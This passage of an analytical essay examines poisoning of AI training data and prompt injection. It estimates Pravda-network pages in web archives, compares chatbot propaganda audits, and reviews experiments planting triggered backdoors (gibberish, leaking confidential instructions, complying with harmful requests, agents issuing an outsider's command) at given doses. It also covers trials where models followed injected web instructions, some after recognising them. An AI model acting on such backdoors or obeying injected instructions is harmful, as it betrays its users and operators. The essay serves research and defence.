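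They note that one page in 36 fits the 3% survival rate they measured on archived maze pages. This sample is too small to test that rate well, since a 3% rate would produce no surviving pages about a third of the time. Still, the surviving page shows that deliberate nonsense can pass through every stage. A single incoherent page among hundreds of millions is unlikely to affect a model. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that for some attacks the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, so a tiny share does not show that a corpus is safe.

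### Training sets that nobody outside can check

All this evidence comes from public archives and open corpora. The largest AI companies run their own crawlers and keep their filters private, and Zhang and colleagues note that these companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what they store. An outsider can estimate whether a planted page would pass FineWeb's filters, but not whether it is in a commercial model's training data. A company may remove pages that an open corpus keeps, or collect pages that Common Crawl's crawler skips at the owner's request.

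The companies could run the same searches on their own data and publish the number of documents searched, the phrases or sources they looked for and the number of matches at each stage of filtering. These searches would still miss poisoned text that has no known marker, but they would give the first figures on how often known poison occurs in the training data of the models most people use. However, the incentives discourage this kind of openness. Ruckdeschel and colleagues warn that public search tools for open corpora could expose their developers to legal action meant for commercial AI companies, which might leave outsiders with even fewer corpora to search.

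## The Pravda network: articles published, crawled and repeated by chatbots

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, but they can question the chatbots built on them. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news, is one of the few cases with published figures for how many articles the sites publish, how many reach a public archive, and how often chatbots repeat them.

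The French agency VIGINUM (2024), which monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, describes several hundred news aggregators and links them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The sites publish nothing original; software copies posts from Russian media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and puts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or politicians.

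### Articles published

The most quoted figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. It comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a US nonprofit, drew ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025. The counts ranged from 3 articles to 1,112, with a mean of 213.4. Scaling up gave 20,273 articles per 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year. (That product is actually for 95 sites. With 97 it would be about 20,700, or nearly 3.8 million a year.)

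The slip matters far less than the sampling error. One site, in Serbian, published 52% of the articles in the sample, and an estimate based on the other nine would have been about 2 million a year. The standard error is roughly half the estimate. The American Sunlight Project considers its figure too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. Adding its actual count and applying the sample mean to the other 96 sites gives about 4.4 million a year. Counting all the busiest sites and sampling only the rest would have given a better estimate.

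*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, puts the number of articles the network published in 2024 at 3.6 million. But the sample dates from 2025, after the network had expanded. Pulse-Z cites a later count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. At 6,000 a day, the total for 2024 would be 2.2 million.

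All these figures count pages. The same article often appears on dozens of the network's sites, so the number of distinct texts must be much smaller.

### Pages in Common Crawl

Far fewer of these pages have turned up in Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If the crawler saved them evenly over twelve monthly crawls of about 2.4 billion pages each, they would make up about 1.4 per million pages, compared with about 8 per million for injections. Including the network's sites in other languages would raise the Pravda figure.

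The thousandfold rise reflects how the crawler selects pages as well as the network's growth. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's crawler began to treat the domain as more valuable in late 2024. The site's sitemap also makes its articles easy to find. Links from other sites may have helped, since Common Crawl ranks domains by their links. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's domains cited as sources on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes. The network's claims can also reach training data indirectly through such citations, even if its own domains are blocked.

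DFRLab says this concentration of propaganda will almost certainly skew future models, but the presence of articles in an archive is weak evidence for that. Its researchers also looked for signs that Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, had learned propaganda articles. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. They had to test other propaganda because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles.

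The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that archiving a page does not guarantee that a model is trained on it. The test can't show that the Reliable Russian News pages were left out of the training data, because a model may learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. The RT result also doesn't show that the text came from Common Crawl, since other sites may have copied the article.

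Nobody seems to have published a count of the network's pages in a finished training corpus. At least one developer has tried to keep them out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and domains sanctioned under EU law. They believe they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way.

### Why two audits in 2025 disagreed

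In March 2025 NewsGuard audited ten chatbots by asking them about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of the answers repeated the false story, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. According to Ridl, a site that covers Russian politics, 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to Pravda sites.

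Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or noting that it was unverified.

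The links depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five on stories from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Zelensky banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on details found only in Pravda stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

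The study would have reported 0% if it had used only the first type, and 12.5% if it had used only the last. The overall 8% depends on the mix of types, just as the rate in cloaking studies depends on the choice of search terms. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have published little about, so a search returns mostly unreliable ones.

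The sample is also effectively smaller than 416 answers, because they come from only 52 combinations of chatbot and question. Just five of those combinations produced any links to Pravda sites. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with such links, and on three questions it linked to a Pravda site all eight times. The zero for widely debunked claims is based on only three questions.

The choice of stories can't explain the whole gap between the two audits, because five of the 13 questions used NewsGuard's stories. Even if all 21 supporting answers had been to those five questions, the rate for them would have been 13%. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters and did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots and ten stories that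 the other audit did not, which may have raised its rate.

An earlier NewsGuard audit also suggests that the share of answers repeating false claims depends more on NewsGuard's method than on the Pravda network in particular. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, June 2024) tested stories from a different group of sites, fake local newspapers created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. The chatbots repeated these stories in about 32% of answers, almost the same share as for Pravda.

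### Audits from 2026

The largest audit so far is *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026). Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers on propaganda themes aligned with the Kremlin's narrative, and the share was lower for questions from ordinary news. No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with it.

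Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. But a small sample makes an estimate uncertain, not necessarily too high. Choosing questions that are likely to produce propaganda does overstate how often it appears in ordinary use, and a larger sample of such questions would not help. Greene and Shapiro's preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, also criticises the opaque way earlier auditors constructed their questions, which seems a more important objection than sample size.

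The Global Disinformation Index, a group that assesses disinformation risks, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It deliberately chose difficult questions, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream media barely covered. About 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated the claim, counting answers that added a warning or contradicted it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%).

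A study by the think tank Demos covered a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that about 17% of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the foundation's claims. Another 31% used its narratives without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. The repetition rate is about 48% if it includes the answers that didn't mention the source.

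Other audits count citations, whether or not the answer is false. ISD asked four chatbots questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. Questions slanted towards Russia produced more of these citations.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, collected 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The language of the question made a large difference.

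| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories spread by Pravda | Story repeated | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Well-known and obscure false claims | Claim supported | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes | Alignment with the narrative | under 10% |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Claim repeated, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
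| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Russian state-attributed source cited | almost 20% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in Russian | Hostile-state source cited | 34.6% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in English | Hostile-state source cited | 9.8% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in Latvian | Hostile-state source cited | 4.0% |

These results can't show a trend because the questions, models and scoring all differ. Most also provide little information about Pravda itself. In the Latvian study, the network accounted for only 1% of the citations of hostile sources, while openly state-run media and institutions accounted for most of the rest. Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, and the answers were generally factual. Data voids may explain why chatbots cite Pravda, but they don't explain why the assistants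 cited Russian state media so often. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants select sources.

### Learned text and retrieved text

A chatbot can repeat a false story because its model learned it in training or because it found the story in a web search just before answering. The wording may be the same either way, so when search is on, auditors can't tell from the answers which happened. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as it would for an ordinary user.

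The links in an answer don't establish whether a chatbot got a claim from a web search or from its training data. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot retrieved the page, but the model may have already learned the claim in training. A missing link doesn't rule out retrieval, since GDI found that Claude had two ways of searching and only one produced citations. In the 2025 study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims and never linked to a Pravda site. It could have learned those claims in training, found them elsewhere or guessed wrong.

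Researchers can separate the effects of search and training by asking the same questions with search on and off, and by including invented claims that nobody has published. Suppose a chatbot endorses 30 of 100 false stories with search on and 6 with search off, and endorses 4 of 100 similar invented claims with search off. Search would then account for about 24 of the 30, and training for about 2. The chatbot might have learned even those 2 from RT or another outlet that Pravda copies. Stories that first appeared after the model's training data ends are another check, because the model can't have learned them.

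The press has often blurred the distinction between the data chatbots retrieve and the data they are trained on. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates the data that chatbots retrieve, while Meduza (2025) reported the same audit as evidence that the network had flooded their training data. The difference matters because a company can block a domain from its search results at once but can't easily remove what a model has learned.

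Blocking has limits too. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the answers agreed with the false claim about as often as before. However, 34 pairs are too few to detect a modest change. The claims may have reached the model through sites not on the list.

### Whether the sites were built for AI

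The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for planting text so that language models will absorb it, and considers this the network's most likely purpose. Its main argument is that hardly anyone reads the sites. They have no search function, their layout is poor and scrolling often fails. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The project also notes that the network began in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Other possible motives it names are aimed at people, namely saturating the internet with pro-Russian content and making claims more believable through repetition.

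Sadeghi and Blachez go further and present deliberate infiltration as confirmed. They quote Dougan telling Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." The remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea of influencing AI this way. But he made it nearly two years after the Pravda network began, and the sites NewsGuard had traced to him were not part of that network.

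The network's crawler-friendly pages and low traffic may also have a more ordinary explanation than an attempt to reach language models. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*, the wider network originally covered local news for Russian speakers, and turned to Ukrainian and Western audiences after the invasion of February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. VIGINUM's first report described the main aim as favourable coverage of the war for a wide audience. Its second report, VIGINUM (2024), notes that TigerWeb sells search-engine promotion. Such a company would build pages that crawlers can read easily, whether or not it was targeting language models. The low traffic could simply mean that cheap, automated sites failed to attract readers.

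Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. This is reasonable evidence against a broad effect on the chatbots they tested, but weaker evidence about intent, because a campaign aimed at search results would also succeed mainly where it had little competition. Their better argument on intent is that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover them, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected topics.

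The evidence fits a network built for search engines and human readers at least as well as one built for AI. Its operators may also have started targeting AI later, after researchers and journalists had publicised the idea.

Pravda's pages count as poisoned documents only if its operators meant to influence a model, because the definition requires that intent. If they did, all 40,000 archived English pages qualify, about eight times the number of spoiled documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl from crawler traps and Poison Fountain. An RT article written for human readers would not count on RT's own site, but an exact copy on a Pravda site might. It is therefore safer to report the number of archived pages from the network separately, because that number is valid whatever the operators intended.

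## Experiments on how much planted text changes a model

A more exact count of the 40,000 archived Pravda pages would not show whether they change a model's answers. Risk depends on both the amount of planted text and its effect, and only experiments can measure the effect. To study training, researchers add a known amount of planted text to a corpus, train a model on it and compare the result with a model trained on clean text. To study agents, they show a model a page that contains an injection and record whether the model follows the injected instructions.

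### Doses as a share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured the dose of planted text as a percentage of the training data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots and tested whether four planted behaviours had survived.

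| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger phrase | Measurable in the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating its confidential instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring one product or a false fact | No | Yes |

The last behaviour most resembles what propaganda or advertising might achieve, because it affects anyone who asks about the topic. The others occur only when the trigger is present. Without it, the models that had learned to produce gibberish wrote as well as clean ones, so ordinary testing would not have exposed them.

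The researchers tested smaller doses only for gibberish. The effect was clear from 0.001% of the data upwards, but not at 0.0001%.

When a dose is defined as a share of the corpus, the amount of planted text grows with the corpus. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1% practical because 4.3% of the data for the open model OLMo came from Wikipedia, and outsiders could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia. Multiplying the two gives nearly 0.3% of OLMo's data, but the 6.5% is an upper limit that nobody is likely to reach.

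The experiments could not show whether the effect depended on the percentage of planted text or the amount. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million planted tokens.

### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data while keeping the number of planted documents fixed, to separate the effect of that number from the effect of the documents' share of the data. Their 72 models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and the others saw half or twice that. The data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions, which were again meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

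The researchers counted the attack as a success if it raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the effect had depended on the documents' share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest.

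This result fits the 2024 result. At the average length of these documents, the dose that worked in 2024 equals about 600 documents, and the dose that didn't equals about 60. The match may be partly coincidence, because the 2024 models had also gone through chatbot training.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The planted share varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. In another test, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

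The figure of 250 has limits. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, and did not check whether the gibberish would survive chatbot training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switching. The largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, so applying the result to a corpus of 10 trillion extrapolates by a factor of nearly 40. The result held steady across a twentyfold range of corpus sizes, which makes the extrapolation plausible but doesn't establish it.

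### Preferences and actions

A reanalysis of results from Graf and colleagues suggests that the amount of planted text also matters more than its share of the training data when the text plants a preference. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two competing brands. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time.

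They reported doses as shares, but each model saw about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to calculate the amounts.

| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
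| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects even when its share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. The models also differed in size, so the comparison isn't perfect.

Most of this effect disappeared after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the increase, while the two largest kept less than 15%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The test used only 20 new questions for each of three brand pairs, so the remaining 2.6 points could be noise. This is more reassuring than the 2024 results, in which planted preferences persisted in chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters. The results may differ because the two teams used different data for the later training.

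Making an agent perform a particular action seems to take much more planted text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that write commands for a computer to run. The planted text was meant to make the agents issue an outsider's command after a trigger. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command.

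When 0.1% of the data was planted, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. For a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Planting less data had far less effect.

| Planted documents | Training runs | Prompts on which the agent issued the command |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 0% in every run |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0% to 1.4% |
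| 50,000 | 3 | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% |

The runs cover different model sizes and triggers, and each setting has only one run. Chance can have a large effect, since three runs of the same setting at the full dose gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%. The results for 50,000 documents therefore neither confirm nor refute the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough.

The zero for 250 documents doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens. Together they contained an eighth as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. A better comparison is with 2,500 of the short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Even that amount produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts, despite the 32 attempts. The effect may be weaker because the behaviour is more complex than gibberish, or because it had to survive several further stages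 of training.

### A theory of general damage

All these experiments planted a specific behaviour. Some planted text, such as the flawed material from Poison Fountain, is meant to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examined how such damage depends on the dose. They trained matching models with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

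Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are fitted to the results. Both C and a changed during training and were higher for larger models at a comparable stage.

Surprisingly, the fitted exponent a was not a whole number. A well-trained model is like a point at the bottom of a smooth valley, where height represents error. A small dose of poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom, height increases with the square of that distance, so a should be 2, and cutting the dose to a hundredth would cut the damage to a ten-thousandth.

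Halder and colleagues prove that this holds under smooth conditions, then look for conditions under which it could fail. They point to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learning method that limits the influence of these examples loses some of that information, but giving them more influence also gives poison more influence. The best compromise depends on the dose, which can produce a fractional exponent.

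They worked out the exponent, a, exactly for a simplified form of regression. It depends on q, a number that describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. When the numbers of parameters and examples grow in proportion, a = q/(q + 2). When data is plentiful relative to the number of parameters, a = 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, reducing the dose to a hundredth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 22 in the first case (a ≈ 0.67) and 1,000 in the second (a = 1.5). With an exponent below 1, each poisoned document does more damage at a low dose than at a high one.

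This theory concerns the share of poisoned data, but it is compatible with the finding about a near-constant number of documents because they describe different effects. A model can have a planted behaviour and still perform normally on clean text. For instance, the poisoned agents matched clean ones on general benchmarks.

The theory's connection to language models is also tentative because it depends on an assumption about how training time affects a model's sensitivity to unusual data. The researchers offer some numerical evidence for this assumption. Their language-model runs used larger shares of poison than the experiments on planted behaviours, so applying the fitted curve to the tiny amounts of spoiled text found in Common Crawl would be speculative.

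### Harmful amounts too small to notice

If 250 documents can be enough to cause harm, a random sample could easily miss them. In a corpus of a billion pages, 250 documents are 0.25 per million, about a thirtieth of the injection rate found in Common Crawl. A sample of 17,168 pages, the number that Ntoulas and colleagues labelled for spam, would have a 0.4% chance of containing even one. A 95% chance would require reading about 12 million pages, which would take one person around 50 working years at half a minute per page.

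The count must also cover the corpus after filtering, because filters remove some planted text. If they keep one planted page in 20, the original crawl would need 5,000 planted pages for 250 to remain. In a crawl of a billion pages, that is 5 per million, and a sample of 17,168 pages would still have only an 8% chance of including one.

Finding more than 250 planted pages doesn't show that a model is in danger either, because every planted document in the gibberish experiments taught the same response to the same trigger. The 9,676 affected pages in the Common Crawl scan contain 283 different templates, and the Pravda pages cover many different stories. For such text, counting the documents that make the same claim would be more useful, but the threshold for changing a model's answer about a news story could be far from 250.

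### Trials with injections from the web

Injections aimed at agents are easier to test, because researchers can show the text to a model that is already trained. Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 distinct injections from their collection and took one page for each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, which gave 5,200 trials, and read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead.

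The formats were plain text, the HTML source, the full server response including its headers, and a snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it. Each format had 1,300 trials.

| Page format | Followed the injection | Failed with an error | Followed it, excluding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
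| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Many pages in the two longest formats were too long for some models to process. Those models gave no usable answer, and the trial counted in their favour because they had not followed the injection. A developer who switched to a model that could read longer pages might see more injections succeed, even if the new model was no easier to manipulate.

The last column excludes these failures. The rate for HTML rises to 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text, so the failures don't explain most of the difference. But excluding them assumes that models would treat the longest pages like the others. For full server responses, a quarter of the trials can't be used to check this.

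Khodayari and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to clues in the HTML, which can show that a sentence is in a hidden element or a comment. Plain text lacks these clues, so the sentence looks like part of the article.

The plain-text rate may understate how often models follow injections they can read. If 20 of the 100 injections were in headers or other parts that plain text omits, models could have read only the other 80, and the rate for those would be 4.9%.

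Small models were the most susceptible, following 8.0% of injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all formats, they accounted for 50 of the 81 successful injections but fewer than a quarter of the trials. The closed-source group, which included GPT models, followed injections in 5 of 800 trials.

Closed-source models pointed out the injected instruction in 25.1% of their answers, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six cases, a model identified the instruction and obeyed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

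The sampling method gave each distinct prompt the same chance of selection, however often it appeared, so these rates describe distinct wordings rather than typical affected pages. A request for random numbers accounts for more than a fifth of all the injections found. The rate per affected page could be much higher than 3.9% if models often obey the most common requests, or much lower if they usually ignore them. The models had no tools and could only write a summary, so the trials do not measure how often an agent would make a payment or delete a file.

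### Tests with stronger attacks

AI companies and security firms usually test agents with attacks that people or programs have designed to succeed, and they often allow several attempts. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

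If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, and at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. The observed rate is lower, which suggests that attacks succeed within a few attempts in some test scenarios and keep failing in others. The rate for one attempt is therefore not enough to predict the rate for many, and a published rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

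More recent Claude models resist injections much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports large gains in resistance during coding, computer use and web browsing. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

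By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% for similar attacks. Other kinds of attack may succeed more often. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and bases its attacks on methods seen in real incidents. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it presents high success rates as a strength of the benchmark. The results are good evidence that the problem remains unsolved, but they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

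### Combining a count with a success rate

Tests with strong attacks estimate what could happen when a capable attacker targets an agent, while trials with text from the web estimate what happens when a model reads the injections already there, many of them crude or harmless. The web trials included small and older models and counted harmless failures, such as changing the language of a summary. Their higher failure rate, 3.9% compared with 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark, therefore doesn't show that web injections are stronger.

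For a rough estimate of present risk, the rate from web trials is the better one to combine with an archive count:

expected successes = page visits × share of pages with an injection × share of injections that the model follows

An agent that opened 10 million archived pages at random would encounter about 80 injections. At a success rate of 3.9%, it would follow about three of them, most likely requests for nonsense or for a refusal to summarise. The archive scan found requests for confidential data or commands that would damage a system on at most 0.13 pages per million. At the same success rate, an agent would follow one of these about once in 200 million visits.

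Substituting Gray Swan's 2.0% rate would not make this estimate more current, because that rate applies to attacks that are rare or absent in the archive. A new trial would be better. The same 100 pages could give a very different result today because the models that read them change every few months, even though the injections in the archive change slowly.

The weakest part of the estimate is probably the assumption that agents visit pages at random. Attackers who manipulate search results, as in the campaigns Zscaler described, can draw a share of agent visits far larger than their tiny share of pages.
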